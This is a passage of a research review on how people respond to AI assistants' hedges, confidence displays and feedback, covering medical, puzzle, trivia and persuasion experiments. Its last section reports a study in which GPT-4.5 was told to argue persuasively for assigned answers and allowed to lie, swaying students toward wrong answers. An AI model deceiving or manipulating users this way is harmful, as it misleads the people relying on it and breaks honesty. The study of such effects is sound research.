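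Three of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and none of the 12 right ones did. A reader who rejected only the answers with contradictory explanations would have had an AUC of about 0.63, although 24 explanations are too few for a reliable estimate.

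## What users do when an answer carries a warning of doubt

Most of the experiments on explanations tested how well people could judge an answer from the text they were given. In ordinary use, someone who doubts an answer can also open a link or search the web. Hedges might therefore be useful even when they don't show which answers are wrong, because they can prompt users to check.

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges with 404 people in the United States. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Most lay people could not answer the questions from memory, and popular search engines did not answer them immediately.

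Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional search assistant, while the fourth had no assistant. The researchers had collected these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. The first group saw the answers without hedges. In the second group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me." In the third, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like." The rest of each answer was the same in all three groups.

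| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Right overall | Right when the assistant was right | Right when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The percentages are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and questions, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the overall figures. For the group without an assistant, "agreed" means they happened to give the same answer.

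First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the assistant and raised their accuracy. The gain came from questions the assistant got wrong. On these, people gave the assistant's wrong answer 67% of the time without hedges and 52% of the time when some of the answers had first-person hedges. But people with no assistant gave the wrong answer only 35% of the time, so the hedges removed less than half of the increase in wrong answers that the assistant had caused.

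### Hedges as a reminder to check

In this experiment, the researchers hedged a randomly chosen half of the answers. A hedged answer was therefore no more likely to be wrong than a plain one, so the hedges had zero cue validity in the lens model.

Participants who saw first-person hedges did better when the assistant was wrong and no worse when it was right. Simply rejecting some of the hedged answers would not explain this, because they would have lost as many right answers as they avoided wrong ones. They must have gotten information from somewhere other than the hedge, by looking things up or thinking harder about the answer.

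Participants' reports partly support this. Those who saw first-person hedges said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Those who saw impersonal hedges spent an average of 2.2 minutes on questions with a hedged answer and 1.8 minutes on the others. In their comments, 13 people said the assistant's hedging had led them to search, and 11 said it had led them to use the links in the answer.

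Hedged answers did not get more clicks on their links, and the three groups with an assistant did not differ significantly in how much they checked overall. The most plausible explanation is therefore that the hedging reminded users to check, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

Having the assistant reduced checking far more than adding hedges increased it. People with no assistant used their own web searches for about 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the assistant's answers without hedges. This extra searching is probably why the group with no assistant did so well.

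That group would lose its advantage if the assistant were more accurate. If an assistant is right with probability $p$, and people are right $A_R$ of the time when it is right and $A_W$ of the time when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is:

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,A_R + (1-p)\,A_W$$

If the assistant were right 90% of the time, the rates in the table imply that people would answer 83% of questions correctly without hedges, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% with no assistant. People would then do better with the assistant than without it, and the hedges would add about three points instead of nine. About half of those three points come from the small difference on questions the assistant got right, which may be due to chance. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better assistant the same way and that the assistant would still hedge half of its answers.

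### First-person and impersonal hedges

Impersonal hedges had weaker effects than first-person hedges in the comparison between groups, and neither the drop in agreement nor the rise in accuracy was statistically significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on these measures, so the evidence that first-person hedges work better is weak.

Impersonal hedges made people less likely to agree with individual answers. The group that saw these hedges agreed with 71% of the hedged answers and 85% of the plain ones, a significant difference. In the group that saw first-person hedges, the figures were 73% and 80%, and the difference was not significant.

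First-person hedges may have made people more cautious about all of the assistant's answers, which would reconcile these results. When the assistant gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. Impersonal hedges seemed to help only on the answers that contained them, where people's accuracy rose to 48%. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, so they only suggest this explanation.

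Participants' explanations of the hedges fit the same pattern. Kim and colleagues asked them when and why they thought the assistant expressed uncertainty. Among people who saw first-person hedges, 21% blamed the assistant's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges more often mentioned conflicting or unreliable information, or a difficult question (52%, compared with 41%). Believing that an assistant has limited abilities gives people a reason to doubt all its answers, rather than only its answer to a difficult question.

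Of the 186 people in these two groups, 102 thought the assistant had been unable to answer the question properly. Five thought it was encouraging them to check. A few gave explanations that would not lead anyone to check, such as avoiding legal responsibility or making the assistant seem more human. Nobody had told participants that the hedges were random.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the assistant. Their willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal hedges. One participant called the assistant "very non-committal." Yet ratings of its competence and honesty hardly differed between the groups. The lower willingness is awkward for a company, because first-person hedges also did the most to prevent overreliance.

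### When hedges mark the wrong answers

Random hedges show how a reminder of possible error can affect users, but a good assistant would hedge mainly when it was wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared hedges that marked errors with hedges that did not.

One study used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person tells an AI system, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. GPT-4.1 chooses from 24 similar pieces, and the person cannot see its choice. In the study, 210 people in the United Kingdom read parts of these recordings and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Only 36% of the moves in the puzzles used for the study were right.

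Each participant saw one of five versions. The last column of the table gives the difference between the share of right moves that people accepted and the share of wrong moves they accepted. Someone who could not tell right moves from wrong ones would score zero.

| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 1 |
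| Message with a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 22 |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 37 |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 10 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 35 |

The original messages did not help participants spot errors. Adding about five words to describe the piece precisely helped considerably, because participants could compare the description with the instruction. Hedging some of the wrong moves helped further, and participants who saw these messages did about as well as those who could see the board.

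The researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put these hedges, which no real assistant could do. Hedging half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones gives an AUC of 0.75, much better than the 0.56 for hedges from the five open-weight models tested in 2026.

For the fourth version, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when its probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. The probability it gave to its chosen piece predicted whether the choice was right with an AUC of 0.65 across all the recorded moves, but only 0.50, no better than chance, on the moves in this study. Compared with the description alone, these hedges lowered acceptance of right moves by 19 points and of wrong moves by only seven.

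Participants noticed both kinds of hedge about equally. They rated how confident the AI system sounded at 59 out of 100 with accurate hedges, 57 with the model's own hedges, and 86 with the description alone. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from cue validity, and much less from cue use.

The random hedges on medical questions helped people, but the equally uninformative hedges in the puzzle study did not, probably because only participants in the medical study could look up the answer. Participants in the puzzle study were reading a recording and had no way to check, so a hedge could only make them more suspicious. They could choose to ask the AI system for an explanation, but they never got a reply. In a live game, some of those questions might have caught errors, so the study may overestimate the harm of poorly placed hedges.

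### Marking doubt inside an answer

A single hedge at the start of an answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. A long medical answer may contain several correct facts and one error, so marking the doubtful part might help users see what to check.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people, using medical questions and measures similar to those of Kim and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, and half of them were wrong. All four groups saw the same answers. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and the other three saw it in different forms:

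- a bar with one percentage for the whole answer
- a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word

The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no sign of uncertainty. They searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the assistant more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that examining the diagram took the place of checking elsewhere. One participant saw no need to verify anything because the tool had already summarized the key information.

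Highlighting words raised agreement with the assistant from 67% to 73% but did not significantly change checking. Some participants found the highlights useful for deciding what to check, while others called them "visual noise." Showing a percentage for the whole answer made people slightly less confident in their own answers but did not significantly change their agreement or checking.

None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. One reason may be that the percentages often showed too much certainty for wrong answers. The researchers left these errors in to reflect what current methods produce. Some participants noticed that the stated certainty did not always match the quality of the answer.

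Checking also did not guarantee a correct answer, because the questions were hard. One participant reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half of the questions right. Even when answers showed no uncertainty, people clicked on links for more than half of the questions, so there was less room for a reminder to help. All participants had used AI models before, and most had a university degree. Many said they checked because AI had given them wrong answers in the past.

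The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the diagram also differed from the highlights in its layout, its numbers and how they were calculated. It was also the only display that presented the answer as arguments for and against a claim. A plainer warning about a single claim, such as "I'm less sure about the dose," might not discourage checking.

### Percentages, labels and sources

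The largest of these studies, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), compared several ways of showing confidence, but it measured participants' impressions instead of their decisions. It included interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 and an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

Each participant in the experiment saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a more prominent label in a chat bubble, a percentage, icons for sources, or the icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed. The confidence indicators showed high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right.

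On average, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, almost the same as for judging lies. The AUC compares ratings from different people, so one person comparing two answers might do better. Still, some of the errors were easy to notice, such as advice to water a snake plant every day.

The confidence indicators carried no information, but high-confidence indicators raised ratings about as much as correct answers did. Both effects were small. Among people who saw any confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence.

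The type of indicator mattered even less. People trusted the chatbot most with confidence labels and least with percentages, but these differences disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that no longer needs an indicator, so the result doesn't mean the indicators failed. Higher trust also doesn't make labels better than percentages, since half of the answers were wrong.

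People disagree about what percentages mean, even though percentages look more precise than hedges. In the interviews, some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she would not need to. Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. Most still said they preferred percentages to labels.

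Warren and colleagues also found in the survey that asking a chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. About 96% of the 1,000 respondents said they checked answers at least some of the time, but only 14 respondents said they always did.

These studies do not show that one format is best. First-person hedges lowered agreement by about six points, a percentage for the whole answer left it nearly unchanged, and highlighted words raised it by about six points. But the hedges always expressed doubt, while the percentages and highlights reflected a model's estimates, which were often confident. A display of 90% confidence beside a wrong answer is closer to an expression of certainty than to a hedge. Highlighting can also reduce agreement. In an earlier study cited by Warren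 and colleagues, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but made people reject more right answers.

Even accurate confidence scores may not improve decisions. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones. Their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases that were difficult for the AI system. Likewise, when participants answered multiple-choice questions, recognizing a doubtful answer did not give them a better one.

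### Plain advice in a word game

Another experiment suggests that moderate doubt may be best. Xu, Song and Lee, in *Confronting Verbalized Uncertainty* (2025), had 156 people play Codenames, a game in which players guess which words on a board a clue refers to. A language model gave them advice that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, regardless of how accurate the advice was.

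However, "medium uncertainty" meant plain text. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes the satisfaction result more clearly, as a preference for plain advice over advice with added hedges or strengtheners. The study therefore supports plain statements but not mild hedges such as "probably."

This agrees with the finding that first-person hedges make people less willing to use an assistant, and with the preferences of people who rate answers during training. The performance result is more surprising, because hedges improved accuracy on the medical questions. One possible reason for the difference is that players of a word game cannot look up the right answer, so a hedge gives them nothing useful to do. The study compared general levels of doubt, so it does not show how people would respond to an assistant that hedged mainly when its advice was wrong.

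### Hedges and citations

If a hedge leads users to check an answer's sources, its value depends on what they find there. Sohn, Hong and Park examined this in a six-person pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*. Participants answered obscure trivia questions with help from a version of ChatGPT. Half of its answers were wrong, and half included "I'm not sure." Each answer had a button that opened a source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants could not search elsewhere.

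Users opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Hedging increased checking much more here than in the study by Kim and colleagues, perhaps because the source was the only place to look and opening it took one click.

Hedges had a small effect on what people finally accepted. They lowered acceptance from 63% to 57% when the source supported the answer, and from 60% to 50% when it did not. Each of these four percentages is based on 60 answers, so the differences are four and six answers.

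The published rates are also hard to reconcile. They imply that participants accepted nearly every unchecked answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of unchecked answers with a supporting one. People who had not opened the source should not have been able to tell which kind it was. The study does not report whether hedges helped people accept more right answers than wrong ones. It suggests that people check more often when checking is easy, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

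### Repeated warnings

Participants in the medical study saw four hedges in about 20 minutes, but a regular user could see thousands. A common objection is that people learn to ignore frequent warnings, as they often do with computer security messages.

The strongest evidence that people pay less attention to repeated warnings comes from outside AI. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain scans in which activity in the areas that process vision fell as people saw the same security warnings repeatedly. It also reports that changing a warning's appearance can counteract this loss of attention. People who get used to ignoring warnings in one place may also ignore similar ones elsewhere.

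The closest equivalent in AI assistants is the standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes. It is the same for every answer, so it cannot help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment that attached one disclaimer to all of a model's advice, suggests that such notices may work best for new users or in short interactions. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some users take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Neither study establishes these hypotheses about repeated use.

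Hedges may hold users' attention better than a permanent notice because they appear only on some answers and their wording can vary. This advantage would shrink if an assistant always hedged with the same phrase, as models trained to hedge sometimes do.

The proportion of false alarms may matter more than the wording. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time and hedges as often as the models tested by Sadi and colleagues, on 25% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. It would hedge 25 wrong answers and 99 right ones out of every 1,000 answers. Only 20% of its hedged answers would be wrong, compared with 64% for the much less accurate models in that study. Unless hedges are better targeted, a more accurate assistant will give more false alarms for every error it flags. Users who learned to ignore the hedges would still lose some information, because only 9% of the plain answers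 would be wrong, less than half the rate for hedged ones.

Few studies have followed, over time, people who see such warnings. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), users of ChatGPT and Claude spent about a week seeing warnings about possible risks in their own conversations. *Safety Nudges* recommends limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often warnings appear, but cautions that its findings may not apply to longer use.

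*Missing Pieces* (Chen, Sadeh and colleagues, 2024) followed 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash as they repeatedly used a tool that recommended when to work. The tool estimated their earnings as either a single figure or a range. One of the versions that gave a range also replaced "it is estimated that you will earn" with a statement of what a driver would earn "on average."

Ranges increased trust, although the researchers had expected them to reduce it by making the tool's errors more visible. The more cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even when their trust was low. First-person hedges had the opposite effect in the medical study, but "on average" expresses much milder doubt than "I'm not sure." The drivers could also compare the estimates with what they earned, and their trust depended on how accurate they thought the estimates had been.

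## Learning what an assistant's hedges mean, with feedback

Unlike the drivers, participants in most of the other experiments never found out which answers were right, so they could not learn how well an assistant's hedges predicted its errors. Zhou and colleagues used a trivia game to test this kind of learning, in the same study that measured how often models from 2023 hedged.

### The capital-cities game

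Participants played with an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin, which answered questions about the capitals of countries such as Palau and Vanuatu. The researchers chose countries that players of an online quiz site found hardest, so that participants would have to go by Marvin's wording. For each question, participants could rely on Marvin or say they would look up the answer later.

The first experiment measured how 25 people understood the wording when they had no feedback and knew nothing about Marvin's accuracy. They saw only the beginning of each reply, such as "I think it's...", with no city. They relied on 89% of the strengtheners, 86% of the plain statements and 10% of the hedges. The table shows some of the 107 openings.

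| Opening | Share of people who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It could be" | 8% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People agreed about the most and least confident expressions but not about those in between. "Probable" and "likely" mean nearly the same thing, yet six of the 25 people relied on the first and 17 on the second. The 10% figure for hedges covers only the clearest expressions of doubt, most of which also contained "maybe." Milder phrases such as "I think" were a separate category, and about half of the participants would have relied on many of them.

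### Plain statements as a sign of certainty

People relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengtheners. Rathi and colleagues later found that people relied on plain statements even more. This makes sense in conversation, where people often mention their doubts, so a plain answer suggests that the speaker knows. That inference is unsafe with an assistant that rarely hedges, because most of its wrong answers will also be plain.

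A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The five open-weight models that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 hedged 128 of their 518 wrong answers and 72 of their 651 right ones. Suppose users relied on 86% of the unhedged answers and 10% of the hedged ones, as people did in the game. The share of wrong answers they relied on would be:

$$\frac{0.86 \times 390 + 0.10 \times 128}{518} \approx 0.67$$

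The same calculation for right answers gives 78%, so the users' decisions would have an AUC of about 0.55. These users respond strongly to hedges, but about 335 of the 348 wrong answers they accept contain no hedge. Teaching them to take hedges even more seriously would therefore help very little. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models should hedge without being asked and use plain statements only when confident.

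### Three versions of the game with feedback

Three new groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds. They saw Marvin's full answer and learned after each decision whether it was right. Relying on a right answer earned one point, relying on a wrong answer lost one, and looking it up scored zero. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, relying on it therefore earns an average of:

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

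A player gains points on average by relying on any answer that is more likely right than wrong. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on Marvin would finish with zero points, the same as a player who looked up everything.

For the first group, every right answer came with a strengthener and every wrong one with a hedge. The other two groups had exceptions in the first 20 rounds: five wrong answers came with strengtheners for the second group, and five right answers came with hedges for the third. In the last 30 rounds, both groups' answers followed the first group's pattern without exception.

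| Marvin's wording | Good decisions, first 20 rounds | Good decisions, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | About 94% | About 99% |
| Five confident errors | 76% | 86% |
| Five needless hedges | 66% | 98% |

The figures in the first row come from how often people relied on each kind of wording, and they are consistent with the reported average of 97% over all 50 rounds. This group had little to learn, since even in the first 20 rounds they relied on 94% of the answers with strengtheners and 7% of the hedged ones. By the later rounds, the rates were 99% and about 1%.

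In the second group, participants relied on 81% of the answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds, although only 66% of those answers were right. Zhou and colleagues describe this as overreliance, but under the game's scoring rule, relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.32 points on average. Someone with only the wording to go on should therefore have relied on every answer with a strengthener. They would have made good decisions about 75% of the time, almost the same as the participants' 76%.

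The harm was clearer in the last 30 rounds, when this group got 14% of its decisions wrong even though following the assistant's wording would have prevented every mistake.

They also relied on 9% of hedged answers, even though every hedged answer in their game was wrong. Zhou and colleagues compare this with 3%, which they give as the rate in the experiment without feedback. But the rate in that experiment was 10%, and 3% matches the group with accurate wording. The confident errors therefore raised reliance on hedges only compared with people who had learned that hedges were perfectly informative.

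Most of the lasting damage was probably to people's trust in right answers. If the 9% also applied to the last 30 rounds, hedged answers would account for about a third of the bad decisions. The rest would come from people choosing to look up right answers that had strengtheners, which they would have done for about one in five such answers.

The needless hedges led to more bad decisions while they were happening but did no lasting harm. The wording was equally misleading in both groups, so the difference must come from how people reacted to it, possibly because participants lost a point for each confident error but only missed the chance to earn one for each needless hedge. Similarly, in experiments by Tenney and colleagues, confident speakers lost more credibility after an error than speakers who had hedged.

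These results come from small groups answering one kind of question, and the points did not affect their pay. The researchers also removed the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to exclude people who were not trying. This may have excluded slow learners too, which would make learning look easier than it is. Lastly, Marvin's accurate wording had an AUC of 1, compared with 0.56 for the hedges of the five open-weight models.

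### How much feedback a user would need

Weaker hedges take longer to learn from. Suppose a user starts with no opinion about an assistant's hedges and keeps count of how often hedged and plain answers turn out to be wrong. A common rule of thumb is to trust a difference once it is twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The number of answers needed is then about:

$$n \approx \frac{4}{(e_H - e_P)^2}\left[\frac{e_H(1-e_H)}{h} + \frac{e_P(1-e_P)}{1-h}\right]$$

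$h$ is the share of answers with a hedge, and $e_H$ and $e_P$ are the error rates of hedged and plain answers. For the five open-weight models, $h$ is 17%, $e_H$ is 64% and $e_P$ is 40%, so the user would need feedback on about 120 answers. If the assistant were right 90% of the time but still hedged the same share of its right answers and the same share of its wrong ones, the user would need feedback on about 400.

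Most people already expect hedged answers to be less reliable, but they would need to see many answers to learn how much less reliable, and what they learned might not last. Liu and Cohan found that the same phrase reflects different levels of internal confidence on different kinds of question. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) also concludes that models' expressions of confidence are unreliable.

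Users of real assistants rarely get such regular feedback, and without it they may not learn at all. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an assistant's advice only when they found out the right answers.

### Earlier and later experiments with percentages

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) had already found that confident errors have a lasting effect. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI system, each with a confidence percentage. The questions had made-up premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the outcome.

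One group saw confidence percentages that were generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones throughout. A second group saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 more normal rounds. The second group bet an average of 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and 78% of its judgments were correct, compared with 89% in the first group.

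Five right answers with low confidence reduced people's bets less than confident errors did, but hurt their earnings almost as much. Earnings later grew by 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no misleading percentages. In the capital-cities game, by contrast, people recovered completely from needless doubt.

A further experiment varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect on bets. Among people who saw five, judgments were nearly as accurate by the last 20 questions as among those who saw none (90% compared with 92%), but bets were still lower (5.3 cents compared with 6.8). People had apparently relearned how to use the percentages without regaining the confidence to bet on them. People also bet less on both mathematics and trivia when all the confident errors were in just one of them.

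A steady bias is easier to correct than a burst of errors. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI system had correctly identified the more common color in a cloud of moving dots. The two colors were equally common, so participants could learn only from the system's stated confidence and the feedback after each of the 50 rounds. The system was right half the time.

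One group used a system that was always overconfident, and their best strategy was to accept only answers with more than 75% confidence. This group correctly judged 55% of answers in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. A group that saw unbiased percentages improved from 62% to 86%, so by the end the overconfidence no longer made participants less accurate.

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the system's stated confidence $c$ into the probability $v$ that a person believes:

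$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the system, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to differences in its confidence. Feedback gradually changes both. When the system states 50% confidence, the last term is zero, so the person's belief depends only on $b$. In the overconfident group, the average $b$ fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so people went from treating a stated 50% as a 65% chance of being right to treating it as a 13% chance.

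This kind of correction works because a consistently overconfident system still gives higher percentages to its right answers. In a fourth group, the system was more confident when it was wrong. People in this group improved from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of them failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. People would presumably have similar difficulty learning what an assistant's hedges mean if it hedged mostly on its right answers.

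Noticing overconfidence can also make people too suspicious. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that people who had help recognizing that an AI system's confidence was wrong trusted its answers less and rejected too much of its advice.

### The same words from different assistants

What people learn about a phrase also depends on the assistant's other wording. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) adapted the trivia game to test this in three experiments with 50 people each. Participants again saw only the beginning of each reply.

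In one experiment, each person played with two assistants that used the same moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's," for two thirds of their answers. For the rest, one assistant used more confident phrases, such as "I'm certain," and the other used hedges, such as "I'm not sure." People relied on answers with the moderate phrases 52% of the time when they came from the confident assistant and 57% when they came from the doubtful one. A moderate phrase seems to sound less certain when the assistant's other phrases are more confident.

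The opposite may have happened in the medical experiment, where first-person hedges seemed to make people more cautious about the assistant's plain answers too. Both effects could occur together, since people also thought the doubtful assistant was less competent than the confident one (2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4). Only 40% would have liked to work with the doubtful assistant again, compared with 74% for the confident one.

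In another experiment, one of two otherwise identical assistants began half of its replies with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" The greetings made it seem much warmer but raised reliance by only about two points on average. The differences between people were larger. Those who thought the greetings made the assistant more competent relied on it more, but this doesn't show that the greetings were the cause. People who relied on it more for some other reason may also have rated it as more competent.

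The question's subject had a clearer effect. People relied on 12% to 15% of hedged answers in mathematics and algebra, compared with 6% to 7% in philosophy, religion and law. They also relied more on moderate phrases in mathematics. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people think of computers as good at calculation. The extra trust is justified if an assistant is more accurate in mathematics, but its wording may not be more informative there. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's wording predicted errors worse than chance on school mathematics problems.

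### The same words in different languages

Readers may also respond to hedges differently in different languages. Rathi and colleagues tested this with bilingual people to compare each person's reactions in two languages. They recruited 45 people for each pairing of English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in each language, again with only the beginning of a reply and no feedback.

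People relied on hedges more often in Japanese than in English, but the same was true of moderate phrases and strengtheners. They relied on strengtheners 79% of the time in Japanese, compared with 66% in English (averaged over all three groups), 62% in German and 55% in French. Reactions to hedges and moderate phrases in French and German did not differ significantly from those in English.

Discounting hedges in Japanese is reasonable if speakers often use them out of politeness. But the phrases themselves may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's most common Japanese hedge was the equivalent of "I think it's," while its most common English hedges included "it could be" and "it might be." In the capital-cities game, 44% of people relied on "I think it's" and only 8% on "it could be." For each language, people who reported advanced proficiency had rated these phrases as weak, but the phrases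 may not be equally weak.

Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer when GPT-4o expressed strong certainty. They multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share that were wrong:

$$\text{English: } 0.66 \times 0.11 \approx 0.07 \qquad \text{Japanese: } 0.79 \times 0.15 \approx 0.12$$

The risk for each strongly worded answer is therefore about 1.6 times as high in Japanese. The calculation assumes people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers, which is true here only because they never saw the answers. It also leaves out hedged answers, which made up most of GPT-4o's answers in Japanese and also affect the total number of wrong answers people would accept in each language.

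## Conversations with an assistant that is consistently wrong

Someone who doubts an assistant's answer might expose an error by questioning it, and someone who has caught several errors might stop listening to the assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues tested both possibilities in four preregistered experiments.

### How the experiments worked

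In Experiment 1, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and many had surprising answers. For example, students had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool (it falls). They got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

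Each student then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in chats of up to five minutes. The adviser was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for in each chat, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. The students knew only that the adviser might not always be correct. After each chat, they answered the question again and then learned the right answer.

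In the first four chats, which established the assistant's track record, a helpful assistant argued for the right answer all four times, a mixed one twice and an unhelpful one never. Each version agreed with the student's original answer in two chats and disagreed in the other two, so students could not judge it by how often it took their side. These chats covered questions the student had felt sure about, with an average confidence of 91%.

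The fifth chat measured how much influence the assistant had by then. It covered a question the student had felt unsure of (21% confidence on average), and the assistant always argued against the student's answer. The assistant was right in about half of these chats, whatever its earlier record, so any difference between the groups should come from the first four chats.

Experiment 2 repeated this with 128 other students, who did not learn the right answers until the experiment was over.

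### Track records with and without feedback

The table shows how often students ended up with the assistant's answer to the final question.

| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

With feedback, the unhelpful assistant was clearly less persuasive than the helpful one. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right four times in a row.

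Even with feedback, 61% is a lot of influence for an assistant that has been wrong every time. The researchers estimated how often students would have switched by chance from their confidence $c$:

$$\frac{1-c}{2} = \frac{1-0.21}{2} \approx 0.40$$

Whether it was unreasonable to follow the unhelpful assistant depends on how much trust a student started with. Suppose the assistant's record suggests that it is right with probability $a$, and the student thinks their own answer is right with probability $b$. Exactly one of the two answers is right, so if the two estimates are independent:

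$$\text{odds that the assistant is right} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{1-b}{b}$$

If 0% confidence means a coin flip, 21% confidence makes $b$ about 0.60. A common way to estimate a probability from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. After four errors, $a$ is then 1/6, and the assistant has a 12% chance of being right about the final question. After four right answers, $a$ is 5/6 and the chance is 77%. A student judging only by these chats should therefore have ignored the unhelpful assistant. But a student who had already seen ten chatbot answers, nine of them right, and counted them along with the four errors would put $a$ at 9/14. That gives the assistant a 54% chance of being right, just enough to justify switching.

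The students seem to have started with a lot of trust. Persuasion was high from the first chat, although Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved itself. Persuasion showed no consistent change in Experiment 2, but feedback on errors reduced it in Experiment 1. When the unhelpful assistant disagreed with students, it persuaded 56% of them in the first chat and 35% in the fourth. The rate rose again in the final chat, probably because students were less sure of their own answers.

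### Arguing against answers people were sure of

The assistant had a harder task in Experiment 3. For each of 420 students, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned students to get feedback or not. About half of the students had no conversation and saw only a hint that named an answer as correct, without giving a reason.

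| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
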